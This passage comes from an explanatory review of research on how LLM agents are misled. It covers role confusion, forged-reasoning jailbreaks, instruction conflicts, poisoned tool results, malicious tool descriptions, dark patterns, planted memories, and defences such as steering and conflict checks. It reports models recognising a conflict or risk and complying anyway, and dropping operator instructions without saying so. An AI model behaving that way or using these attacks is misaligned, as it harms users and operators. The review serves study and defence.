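where the sum runs over all five roles and training sets the weights *w* and *b*. The result is five probabilities that add up to 1. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the reasoning role "CoTness", after "chain of thought", the usual name for a model's written reasoning. They kept a probe only if it also identified the roles in real conversations, which it had never seen in training.

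They first applied the probes to a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open models. With the correct labels in place, the model's reasoning scored 85% on CoTness and the user's messages scored 3%. When the researchers removed every label, the reasoning still scored 83%. When they put the whole conversation under the user label, the reasoning scored 85% on CoTness and only 2% on Userness. Although the probes had learned only from labels, they responded to the style of the text, even when the label contradicted it.

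The pattern in that conversation also appeared in 200 conversations on each of four models. User-written text kept a Userness of 76% to 88% after the researchers relabeled it as tool output, and its score as tool output stayed below 20%. A supplier who writes like a manager would probably gain undue authority with a model in the same way.

To test whether the contents of these hidden states affect behaviour, Ye and colleagues designed an attack that should work only if the model misidentifies the speaker. They added text to each request that imitated the target model's own reasoning and concluded that the request was allowed. Without this text, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of 313 harmful requests. With it, gpt-oss and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and the GPT-5 models with 17% to 52%. Absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well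 as plausible ones (60% against 63%).

The researchers then had another model rewrite each forgery in ordinary prose, keeping the argument but removing the style. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%. The paper gives these figures both for all its models together and for gpt-oss-20b alone, but it reports a large fall in every model. If the argument had made the attacks work, the plain versions should have worked too.

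The same approach applies to ordinary injections against agents, such as the earlier example of a hidden command to upload a secret file. Ye and colleagues placed one fixed command of this kind in 212 different framings, some of which simply declared that the user had written it. They then measured the Userness of the command itself, excluding the framing, in gpt-oss-20b. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where Userness was lowest and 70% of the time where it was highest. Higher Userness went with higher success even among framings that declared the same role.

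This is good evidence that role confusion predicts success, but weaker evidence that it causes it. The researchers changed the text around the command, not the hidden state itself, so a framing could have raised Userness and separately made the command more effective.

Gupta and Tembey (2026) provide a partial independent check in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*. They adapted the role probes to two open models from 2026 and measured how strongly injected text registered as system text. They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt, where 0.5 is chance level. On Qwen3.6-35B, the AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones. On Gemma-4-26B, the gap was much smaller, with 0.80 for successful attacks and 0.76 for failed ones. Role confusion is therefore linked to attack success in both models, but it seems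 to explain less in Gemma.

### Knowing roles and knowing attacks

According to Ye and colleagues, a model resists an injection in one of two ways. With *role perception*, it registers the text as tool output and ignores any command in it, whatever the wording. With *attack memorisation*, it recognises the command as a type of attack from its training. The two look identical on a benchmark of familiar attacks, but only role perception would protect the model from a new type of attack.

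They conclude that current models rely on memorisation, and their results on gpt-oss-120b fit this well. That model followed ordinary injections in at most 2% of cases, but it also registered user-style text in tool output as 85% user text, so its resistance probably didn't depend on the label marking the text as tool output. When the injection included forged reasoning, a new type of attack at the time, the success rate rose to between 56% and 70% on every model tested.

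Memorisation also interferes with legitimate requests. A model that has learned to reject requests to send out confidential files can't reject only those from suppliers if it can't reliably tell who is speaking. It will also be less likely to comply when the manager asks it to send the bids to the company's lawyer. Ye and colleagues add that the model's behaviour then depends less on the user's authority and more on the model's own judgement of what is allowed.

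The choice between two mechanisms seems too narrow, however. An assistant could also refuse to forward the bids because forwarding them doesn't help the manager compare offers. To do this, the assistant only has to understand the task, without reading the label correctly or remembering similar attacks.

### Ranking the sources wrongly

Some failures occur without any impersonation. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) took 100 everyday tasks, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, and added pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as English or French, or more than 300 words or fewer than 50. They put one instruction in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then swapped them. With six types of conflict, this gave 1,200 cases that a program could grade. The six models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are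 out of date.

With only one instruction to follow, the models obeyed it 75% to 91% of the time. When instructions conflicted, they followed the system prompt in only 10% to 46% of replies, averaged over several prompt designs. The highest rate was only 64%, from GPT-4o on the simpler prompts with an added line saying that the model must always follow the system prompt's instruction. The replies rarely mentioned the conflict.

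Geng and colleagues then put both instructions in one user message and attributed them to sources of different social standing. The table shows the share of replies that followed the higher-ranked source's instruction, excluding replies that satisfied neither.

| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | Scientific journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
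| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

They read this as evidence that models absorb social hierarchies from their training text and respond to them more than to message roles. The table only partly supports this. They swapped the instructions evenly between the two sources, so a model that ignored the attribution should score about 50%. By that standard, GPT-4o mini deferred to the chief executive and the journal, Qwen barely did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored the other source. Only the appeal to a majority had a clear effect on all three models. Still, anyone, including a supplier, can write that most experts agree, and that phrase had more effect than a system label that only the harness can attach.

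Ye and colleagues point out that behaviour alone can't show whether a model misread the source of a text or identified it correctly and disregarded its rank. To find out, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) examined a model's hidden states in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They tested eight models on 41 pairs of conflicting instructions and compared each system–user conflict with the same conflict inside one channel. Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, followed the system prompt in only 10% of conflicts, less often than the comparison predicted. Its hidden states nevertheless contained a readable signal about how to resolve the conflict, so its preference for the user didn't come from a lack of that information.

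### Where reasoning models go wrong

A reasoning model provides more evidence, since it writes out its steps. Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, used that written reasoning to find the first step at which a reply went wrong. They distinguish the following failures:

- *Instruction identification*: the reasoning leaves out or misstates an instruction that matters.
- *Conflict resolution*: the reasoning covers the relevant instructions but lets the wrong one prevail.
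- *Response realisation*: the reasoning reaches the right decision and the reply doesn't carry it out.

Identifying instructions is hard because the same text can be data in one task and a request in another. If a supplier emails to ask about the delivery date, the assistant should report the question when the manager wants a summary of the inbox, but act on it when the manager has asked for the suppliers to be answered.

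Kariyappa and Suh took existing test cases in which a user's message conflicts with the system prompt, and inserted zero, four or eight harmless exchanges before the conflicting message. They used 541 cases about formatting rules and 1,860 about safety at each length. The safety cases included attempts to extract a protected phrase. A program checked the replies, and a language model then classified each failure based on the reasoning behind it.

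Failures generally became more common as the distance between the system prompt and the conflicting instruction grew. The type of failure depended on the model. On formatting rules, Qwen3.6-35B mostly chose the wrong instruction when the two were close together, and mostly overlooked the system's instruction when they were far apart. On safety cases, it usually identified both instructions and chose the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on safety cases mainly at the last step, when it wrote the response. In one case, the system prompt contained a secret access code and forbade the model to reveal it. The user asked for pseudocode describing the system's instructions. The model's reasoning included the rule that the code must not appear, but the pseudocode contained it anyway.

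In a smaller experiment, a system prompt told Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for a reply in French. After one intervening exchange, the model kept to English 61.7% of the time, and after eight exchanges it never did. Yet it could still detect the conflict. When the researchers asked it whether the user's message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it answered almost perfectly at every conversation length.

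Gupta and Tembey report that Dong and colleagues found something similar in an agent. Dong's team examined 634 steps at which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and a probe had detected signs of it. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but continued without defending against the injection.

Claims that models recognize fabricated authority but obey it anyway depend heavily on how researchers measure recognition. The first version of *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reported this behavior in nearly every trial. The second version withdrew the finding because the automatic check for recognition had mostly matched negated phrases.

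Kariyappa and Suh's method is similarly limited because a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produced its reply. They treat that reasoning as evidence, not as a reliable record. Their conflict-resolution category also includes cases where the model attributed an instruction to the wrong source, so some of the failures they count as ranking instructions incorrectly could be role confusion.

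### Position, role and label

Unlike a supplier's email, a system prompt comes first, has a privileged role, and contains wording that identifies it as the operator's policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these features separately while keeping the text of each instruction fixed.

Their test has 1,080 scenarios with conflicting instructions from up to five sources: the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a note the agent saved in an earlier session. One scenario asks for data with named fields, and each source specifies a different capitalisation style. The researchers ran 14 open models of very different sizes, most of them both with and without written reasoning, giving 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million replies. A program graded every reply. The percentages below leave out replies that followed none of the sources.

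Position strongly affected which instruction models followed, but the effect depended on whether the instructions shared a message. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time. When they were in separate messages, models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and in most configurations they favored the later one.

The operator's policy normally comes first, in a separate message, and this placement works poorly. When a later instruction conflicted with the policy, the Qwen 3 models followed the policy in 6% to 17% of cases and the Qwen 3.5 models in 12% to 42%. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed it, in 63% and 76% of cases. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow the instruction hierarchy, which may explain the difference, but the gpt-oss and Qwen models also differ in message format and other respects.

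Laddha and colleagues compared a policy in the real system message with the same words in an ordinary user message, introduced there as the operator's policy. Surprisingly, when the task was to call a tool or write a file, the system message did worse in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points. The system role itself may not be the cause, because all these models also receive their tool descriptions in the system message, so moving the policy also changed its position relative to those descriptions. The drop didn't appear in any configuration in formatting tasks, which involved no such tools.

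Models also often followed tool output over the user. When the two conflicted, even gpt-oss-120b followed the user only 69% of the time. The tool read a configuration file, which an agent might reasonably take as guidance, so this was a milder test than an instruction from a stranger. But the user had asked for something else, and the models should have followed the user every time.

In a keyword search, at most 2.9% of the models' replies to two-way conflicts mentioned the conflict or hedged. A manager who reads only the finished work would therefore seldom learn that the assistant had dropped an instruction.

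Laddha and colleagues tested only open models, and most of their instructions were one line long. When they embedded the instructions in realistic text, the rate at which the gpt-oss models upheld the operator's policy fell by 15 to 30 points, while the rate for the Qwen models rose in some cases and fell in others.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

All these studies find that the official role is one cue among several, and often a weak one. Style, a claim about who is speaking, an appeal to a majority and the order of the text can all outweigh it, and an attacker controls most of these. A difference in language also has a small effect. In *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), 12 of 13 models followed the higher-ranked instruction more often when the two instructions were in different languages, by 3 percentage points on average.

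The two accounts differ over what a model would do if it always knew the source of a piece of text. Ye and colleagues argue that models fail to perceive the source correctly, and that a robust defence requires boundaries that survive into the hidden states. The results on reasoning models suggest that this would not be enough, since Gemma could detect the conflict between the English rule and the French request and still broke the rule. The two accounts partly concern different situations. Most of Kariyappa and Suh's cases, like those in *Control Illusion*, involve a conflict between a system prompt and a real user who isn't impersonating anyone, while Ye and colleagues study text disguised as something else. An indirect injection is closer to the second situation, so role confusion is probably the better explanation of why the assistant would obey the supplier.

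The effect of position is harder to reconcile with an explanation based on perceived role. Ye and colleagues found that text registers less as system text the later it appears, even inside system labels. They use this to explain why long system prompts lose priority towards the end. But Laddha and colleagues found that moving a policy to the end of the conversation strengthened it in both model families that allow such a test, with gains of 20 to 48 points for Qwen 3 and 12 to 20 points for gpt-oss. If perceived role decided the outcome, the move should have weakened the policy. The influence of recent text seems to depend little on who the model takes the speaker to be.

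Role labels also had a substantial effect on the behaviour of gpt-oss, one of the families in which Ye and colleagues found that style dominates the hidden states. When conflicting instructions came at the end of the conversation, gpt-oss followed them about 88% of the time if they were in a real developer message, and 54% to 63% of the time if the same words were in a user message. The safest reading is that models combine several cues and that training changes how much each one counts.

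### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to put the policy, or a copy of it, after the text that might conflict with it. Late placement helps, but on Qwen 3 it gave the policy a majority of wins in only 3 of 10 configurations. Laddha and colleagues also warn that injected text benefits from being recent. An agent keeps reading new emails after any reminder, so the attacker's text can often come last.

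Steering changes the model's computation while it runs. V-Steer, the method of Zeng and colleagues described earlier, acts on the model's attention heads, the components that collect information from earlier tokens. Each head stores a list of numbers *v*ₜ, called a value, for every token *t*, and gives each token a weight *α*ₜ when it predicts the next one:

head output = Σₜ *α*ₜ × *v*ₜ

V-Steer estimates how much each of the two conflicting passages contributes to the most likely next token through each attention head. In heads where the lower-ranked passage contributes more, it multiplies that passage's value vectors by 1 − γ₋ and the higher-ranked passage's by 1 + γ₊. Suppose a head gives the operator's instruction an attention weight of 0.2 and the user's a weight of 0.6. Doubling the operator's value vectors and halving the user's has the same effect as changing the weights to 0.4 and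 0.3, so the operator's instruction counts for more.

V-Steer edits only the values, and only once, which avoids two problems with editing the attention weights directly. The weights have to add up to 1, so changing one changes all the others. Editing them also prevents the software from using a fast method of computing attention, which can make generation up to 2.4 times slower.

The large gain described earlier for Llama 3.1 70B came on the simpler prompts from *Control Illusion*. On the same prompts, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 6.8% to 83.5%. V-Steer can also counteract social cues. Llama 3.1 70B followed an instruction attributed to the more senior person in 42.5% of simple cases, and in 15.9% after steering against that instruction. But V-Steer strengthens whichever passage is marked as privileged, so if the harness has labeled a supplier's text as the user's, steering could strengthen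 the attack.

It is also unclear whether steering the signal that role probes detect could fix role confusion. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy alone doesn't determine whether intervening on the signal it detects will change the model's behaviour.

Models detect conflicts better than they act on them, and Kariyappa and Suh use this in two methods. In the first method, another copy of the model reads the same conversation in parallel and looks only for conflicts. If it finds one, the harness discards the reply in progress, adds a warning and starts again. In the second, the model drafts a reply, checks it against the higher-ranked instructions and rewrites it if necessary. Checking the draft can catch failures at any step, including the last one, but it increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the parallel check.

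Checking the draft reduced violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% in Gemma-4-31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides injections in tool output, both methods reduced attack success on Gemma from 3.7% to zero and left its utility about the same. Claude raised more false alarms, warning unnecessarily in 21% of harmless safety-related conversations when it checked its own drafts.

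The checks worked less well against an attacker who could revise each attack up to eight times. On GPT-5.3, the parallel check reduced attack success by 45% and the check on the draft reduced it by 30%. The parallel check had flagged nearly all of the attacks that still succeeded, but the model broke the rule despite the warning. Better detection alone would not have stopped those attacks.

Operators who run open models can also look for injections in the model's internal signals. Gupta and Tembey compared five such methods on 2,000 attacks per model, including PIShield, which learns to separate clean prompts from injected ones, and Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's instruction. On Gemma-4-26B, PIShield had the higher overall score, 0.94 against 0.71, but Attention Tracker was better at detecting the attacks that the model had obeyed, scoring 0.89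 against 0.82. Most of the attacks in the test had failed, and PIShield was best at detecting those. On Qwen3.6-35B, Attention Tracker had a much wider lead on the attacks that the model had obeyed, 0.95 against 0.64.

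## How an agent that obeys the right people can still be misled

Even if the repairs in the last section stopped the office assistant from ever following a supplier's orders, a dishonest supplier could still win the deposit with a forged safety certificate.

*AgentLSD* (Golinelli, Drago and colleagues, 2026) calls this *adversarial task contamination*. The attacker adds misleading material to the agent's surroundings but leaves the task and the test of success unchanged. The material can include planted instructions, but it doesn't have to. Different deceptions affect different kinds of decisions that the agent makes as it works.

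| What the attacker plants | Example for the office assistant | Decision it bends |
|---|---|---|
| False facts | A forged safety certificate | What to believe |
| False signals of quality | Invented customer reviews | Which supplier to choose |
| A misleading tool description | A comparison tool that presents itself as the standard one | Which tool to use, and what to give it |
| A deceptive page layout | An order form with costly insurance already ticked | Which option to take |
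| A trail of false references | Reports that keep citing one another | Where to look next, and when to stop |
| A false memory | A saved note that the supplier passed an inspection | What to believe in later tasks |

### How far a certificate should change the assistant's mind

Bayes' rule gives the right answer for the forged certificate, provided the assistant has the right numbers. Suppose half of all suppliers are sound, so that the assistant starts with a 50% belief that this one is. Suppose also that 90% of sound suppliers show a safety certificate, and 10% of unsound ones do. After seeing a certificate, the assistant should believe

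P(sound | certificate) = (0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 90%

Now add a 50% chance that an attacker planted the certificate, whatever the truth about the supplier. A planted certificate always appears, so the chance of seeing one from a sound supplier rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. The chance of seeing one from an unsound supplier rises much further, to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The same rule now gives

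P(sound | certificate) = (0.95 × 0.5) ÷ (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.5) ≈ 63%

The certificate is still some evidence, because there is an even chance that nobody tampered with it. If the chance that an attacker planted it were 10%, the assistant's belief should rise to about 83%. If the assistant knew that an attacker had planted it, its belief should stay at 50%.

An assistant that goes to 90% anyway has treated text that an attacker could write as independent evidence. This error grows with more documents. Suppose the supplier sends a certificate, a test report and a customer reference, each as informative as the certificate alone. Treating them as independent raises the assistant's belief to 99.9%. But if there are even odds that one attacker planted all three or none, its belief should still be only about 63%. Discounting each document separately gives 84%, which is still too high because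 it assumes three separate chances of forgery when there was only one.

A real agent doesn't have these probabilities, and the hardest to estimate is the chance that an attacker planted the certificate. That chance also depends on the agent, because an attacker has most reason to forge whatever the agent is known to rely on. The certificate becomes useful evidence again if the assistant can confirm it somewhere the attacker can't write, such as the certifier's own register. This is one reason for the checks on actions discussed later.

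### Poisoned search results

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) tests how agents behave when their tools return false information. Its software, Potemkin, sits between an agent and its tools and alters the results before they reach the agent. The simulated attacker can't see the agent's system prompt or change the model. The main experiments cover more than 11,000 runs on five agents, all built on models from 2024.

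In one group of experiments, the agents had to judge whether claims from a public fact-checking dataset were true. The researchers made one, three or five of the ten retrieved passages false. They then measured the *drift rate*, the share of verdicts that were wrong, excluding cases where the agent said it couldn't tell.

Without an attack, the agents were wrong 7.9% of the time. One false passage in ten raised this to 40.2%, three to 55.8%, and five to only 57.9%. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control most of what an agent reads.

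The tone of the false passages also affected the drift rate, but not in the way the researchers expected. Passages written like a neutral news report produced a drift rate of 54.8%, compared with 42.4% for formal, citation-heavy ones and 36.9% for rumours. Zhan and colleagues suggest that training has made models less likely to accept overtly persuasive text. If so, a neutral tone would make the dishonest supplier's certificate more likely to mislead the agent.

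They also report that agents rejected true claims 14.5% of the time when the wording included hedges such as "results suggest", compared with 6.8% when it was confident. This finding needs more support. The whole increase came from two of the five models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose rejection rates each rose from 6.7% to 26.7%. Those percentages look like one and four errors out of fifteen.

### Trails that lead nowhere

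The other experiments targeted the agent's choice of where to look next. The agents followed references through a network of 9,878 real academic papers, into which the researchers had inserted fake papers that cited one another in a loop. An agent had ten tool calls for each task, and it could waste them by following the fake papers' references even if it believed nothing in those papers.

In the supplier example, the equivalent might be a test report that refers to an annex, which refers to a standard, which refers back to the report. Even if the assistant never accepts the supplier's claims, it could run out of steps following these references before it opens the third offer.

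The table shows the drift rate when five of ten passages were false, and the share of runs in which the agent entered a loop. The results for the bottom five agents in the table come from a smaller repeat of the tests on newer models, with about 100 scenarios each.

| Agent | Drift rate | Trap entry rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 36.2% | 25.3% |
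| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B (2024) | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |

Llama 3's low entry rate is misleading. It both retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those 8. An agent that barely uses its tools has few chances to be misled through them, and Zhan and colleagues sensibly recommend treating such an agent as untested.

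The newer models accepted fewer falsehoods, with an average drift rate of 42.5% compared with 58.4% for the older ones. They entered traps at an average rate of 72.7%, the same as the four older agents other than Llama 3, but some got out sooner. Once trapped, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent less than a fifth of their steps on fake papers, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet spent around half.

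Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and resisting false trails are separate abilities. They trained a simple statistical model to predict which attacks of one type would succeed, then tested it on the other type. It scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other, where 0.5 is chance. Knowing which cues make a false passage convincing therefore does little to help a tester predict which trails will trap an agent.

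Their table doesn't support their further claim that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. In the older group, excluding Llama 3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. In the newer group, the two agents with the lowest drift rates also had the two lowest entry rates. A developer still has to test for both attacks, because a model can resist one well and the other poorly, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

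### False signs that the work is finished

An attacker can also trick an agent into stopping early. Golinelli and colleagues give the example of a security agent investigating a break-in. An attacker who controls the log files can add an entry marking the problem as "remediated", and the agent may close the investigation even though nobody told it to.

Their experiments used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a purpose-built website to recover a hidden string called the flag. Six models first tried 11 challenges without traps and captured 41% of the flags. The researchers then added traps (fake flags, decoy pages and misleading hints) to the more solvable challenges, but left the real solutions unchanged. They tested the four strongest models on these, using a reduced set for GPT-5.

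The agents that still found the flag typically needed about 20 more turns than in a clean run, where success usually took 10 to 30. The effect on success varied much more. Decoys that redirected the search eliminated roughly half to two-thirds of gpt-oss-120b's successes but hardly any of Gemma-4-31B's. False confirmations did less damage, probably partly because the agents could check a flag and carry on if it was wrong. An investigator reading a forged log entry may have no way to check it.

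Some of the traps told the agent to check a particular page, so the figures don't isolate deception without instructions. They do show wasted effort, which the attack success rate would miss because an agent can waste half its effort and still recover the right flag.

### Fake credentials in a simulated market

In the Microsoft paper *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which AI agents do both the buying and the selling. Each buying agent received a customer's request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with live music, and had to find the business that met every requirement at the lowest price. It could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

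Some businesses put false material in their descriptions. One version claimed awards and certifications, another invented reviews and popularity figures, and a third warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The researchers compared these with two prompt injections that posed as system instructions. (The stronger injection mixed orders with false reports about competitors, a combination that the next section takes up.)

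These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted the false claims well, though Gemini sometimes followed the stronger injection. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and the small Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable. Injections often redirected all of their payments to the dishonest business, and invented credentials and reviews also led the two open models to pay it more.

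However, the market was an easier test than the forged certificate. The customers cared about the menu, the amenities and the price, so an agent could resist a fake award by ignoring all awards. The office assistant can't ignore safety certificates if the manager cares about safety. Sonnet's result shows that it kept to the customer's criteria, but not that it would doubt false evidence about one of them.

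Every model also had a weakness that a business could exploit without lying. When several businesses sent offers, the buying agents chose the first to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time, and almost never the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the agents take the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers, so a business gains more by answering quickly than by improving its price.

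When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of search results from three to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. The researchers suspect that irrelevant conversations and early poor offers make the bias towards the first offer more harmful.

### Tools that describe themselves

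An agent usually can't see the code of the tools it uses, so it chooses between them by their names and descriptions, which the tools' developers write. Many harnesses place these descriptions near the top of the prompt, and the open models in the position experiments described earlier received them in the system message. Text that an unknown developer wrote to promote a tool can therefore reach the model labeled as coming from the operator.

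In *Social Engineering of AI Agents* (2026), Vuorinen and Mäkinen varied the description of a web-search tool and measured how often GPT-4o, a 2024 model, chose it. The model had six tools and attempted each of 20 office tasks three times. It chose the web-search tool in 8 of 60 attempts when the description was neutral, 9 when the description called the tool "recommended", and 21 when it called the tool required, official and mandatory. Nearly all of the increase to 21 came from the model choosing another tool, which did much the same job, less often.

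The experiment looks more like an instruction-hierarchy failure than a judgement failure, though Vuorinen and Mäkinen interpret it as social engineering through authority. A description that calls a tool mandatory is close to an instruction, and the mild version, which only praised the tool, had almost no effect. The experiment is also small, and because the model ran at a setting that makes its answers nearly repeatable, most of the change came from four tasks in which it switched tools.

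*ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a tool's description can mislead an agent without giving it orders. The attack targets both the agent's choice of tool and the data it passes to that tool. A user has to install the malicious tool first, perhaps from a public directory. The tool doesn't normally have access to the user's request or the conversation, so the attacker has to get the agent to send them.

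Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes tool names and descriptions. The model earned a higher reward when a test agent selected the tool and passed it more of the private context. The descriptions present the tool as a normal part of the work and the private information as something the tool needs to give a correct result. The attack worked on users' requests, conversation histories and lists of installed tools, and it also worked against agents running on different models from the one used in training.

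The office assistant might install a tool for comparing quotations whose description says it is most accurate when it receives every offer in full. Giving it the competing bids would then look like careful work. The outcome is the same as when the supplier ordered the assistant to forward them, but the text doesn't need to tell the assistant to send anything to anyone. Jia and colleagues found that existing detectors miss such tools because the detectors look for explicit malicious instructions or suspicious wording.

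### Deceptive pages

Web designers have long used *dark patterns*, interfaces that steer people into something they didn't intend, such as buying insurance that the page preselected. One common type is sneaking, which *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) defines as hiding or delaying information that would have led the user to object. A web agent sees the same pages and can be misled in the same ways.

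Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, tested agents against dark patterns in 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones. On the generated sites, the dark patterns succeeded 59.6% of the time against the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, and 78.5% against the worst, which used GPT-4o. They succeeded 31.0% of the time against people. When the researchers removed the dark patterns, every agent completed almost all of the tasks, and none ended up with an unwanted result.

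The agents' written reasoning suggested three kinds of mistake. Some agents never noticed the trick, for example when a site had quietly added a donation to the basket. Others believed it. Given two air fryers at the same price, one agent picked the one marked as reduced from nearly twice as much. In the third kind, the agent recognised the trick but still chose the wrong answer. It identified a privacy question as a deceptive double negative, correctly worked out which answer would allow data sharing, decided against sharing, and then chose the answer that allowed it.

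Cuvin and colleagues report that larger models were more susceptible to dark patterns, which succeeded 38.5% of the time against the smallest version of Qwen2.5-VL and 73.7% against the largest. Allowing Gemini 2.5 Flash more reasoning also made it more susceptible. In one task, with little room to reason, it dismissed a pop-up as marketing. With more room, it closed the pop-up but later recalled it as a possible clue to a good product, and bought the product.

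Part of this trend may arise simply because weaker models fail before they reach the trap at the checkout, much like Llama 3 in the citation network. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7% of its tasks, and about half its runs achieved neither the user's goal nor the attacker's.

In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) reached a much less alarming result. They inserted dark patterns into 55 live websites and compared how often five agents and 29 people avoided them. The people avoided 67.5% and the agents between 62.4% and 68.3%, with no detectable difference overall. Most participants thought the dark patterns were part of the original sites.

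People did about equally well in both studies, but the same model's results could differ widely. GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the tricks on the generated DECEPTICON sites and 31.7% in SusBench, though the studies used different harnesses. The mix of tricks explains some of the gap. Both people and agents in SusBench did badly against covert tricks, avoiding only 11% of hidden information and 29% of preselected options. Nearly half of the real sites in DECEPTICON used sneaking, which relies on the same methods. SusBench also included several more obvious tricks that almost nobody fell for.

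The two studies' results still differ on fake popularity. It misled most DECEPTICON agents about 90% of the time, while people and agents in SusBench avoided it 93% of the time. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference. SusBench's instructions were specific enough that an agent wouldn't need to ask a question, whereas DECEPTICON included requests such as buying the "best" air fryer. An invented review has little influence on the choice if the user has already named the product. If this is right, such signals are most dangerous in tasks that leave the choice to the agent, like the supplier comparison.

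The harness also affects which tricks work. In SusBench, some agents saw only a screenshot, and others also received a list of the page's buttons. The list helped agents find a pop-up's hidden close button, but it sometimes separated a disguised advertisement from the small label above it, so the model saw an ordinary button.

*When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that tests agents on pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair have the same workflow, available actions and scoring, and differ only in whether a chart on the page is misleading. If the agent's action changes, the chart is the likely cause.

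### Planted memories

Many agents keep a memory between tasks. Jia and colleagues describe it as a store of user preferences and summaries of past interactions, which the harness retrieves when a new task begins. A false fact that gets into this store can remain there after the message that introduced it is gone.

Suppose the assistant reads the forged certificate in March and saves a note that the supplier has passed its safety tests. In June the manager asks for another order, and the harness puts the note into the prompt. The note is in the assistant's own words and doesn't record that the claim came from the supplier. The assistant has therefore lost the information it needed to estimate the chance that the claim was planted, which the earlier calculation used. If the certificate is still in the inbox, the assistant may also count it as confirmation of the note, although the note was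 based on that same forgery.

The assistant could record each fact's source with it, but summaries usually drop such details first. The market and website experiments provide little evidence of how often this happens in practice, because their tasks were separate. In Bansal and colleagues' market, for example, the agents didn't learn from earlier purchases, so a fake review could lead to at most one bad meal per customer.

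### What human judgement adds

Human assistants also read forged certificates, yet most companies survive. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, published on Schneier on Security, the security writers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan try to explain why. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash in the drawer, which no worker would do.

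Schneier and Raghavan attribute this to several layers of defence. People have instincts about risk, which make them especially careful with anything they can't undo. They remember who has treated them well or badly. Workers also have training, procedures and a manager to ask. Together these let a person judge what they see and hear by who is asking and what is normal in the job. When something feels wrong, people stop and think again, which Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex.

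Schneier and Raghavan argue that language models reduce all this context to similarity between pieces of text. They add that models answer even when they lack the information to do so, tend to produce pleasing responses, and learn mostly from average cases, although security depends on rare ones. They conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people" and can be manipulated with flattery, appeals to the crowd and false urgency.

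The cash-drawer order is an instruction-hierarchy failure, but much of the argument applies better to judgement failures. Its example of human weakness is a judgement failure. A man telephoned fast-food restaurants claiming to be a police officer, and over long calls persuaded managers to strip-search their employees. The managers had instincts, training and procedures, but he persuaded them by changing what they believed was happening.

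The best reply to Schneier and Raghavan is that they compare a person inside an institution with a model on its own. The worker can refer an odd request to a manager because the restaurant has provided one. Young, well-educated people did no better than the agents when Guo and colleagues tested them on deceptive websites with nobody to consult. The strongest models in the Microsoft market also resisted the appeals to popularity and fear that were expected to fool them. A model can also have something like an interruption reflex. OpenAI's agent in SusBench asked for confirmation so often that the researchers had to set up a second model to reply, usually with a yes.

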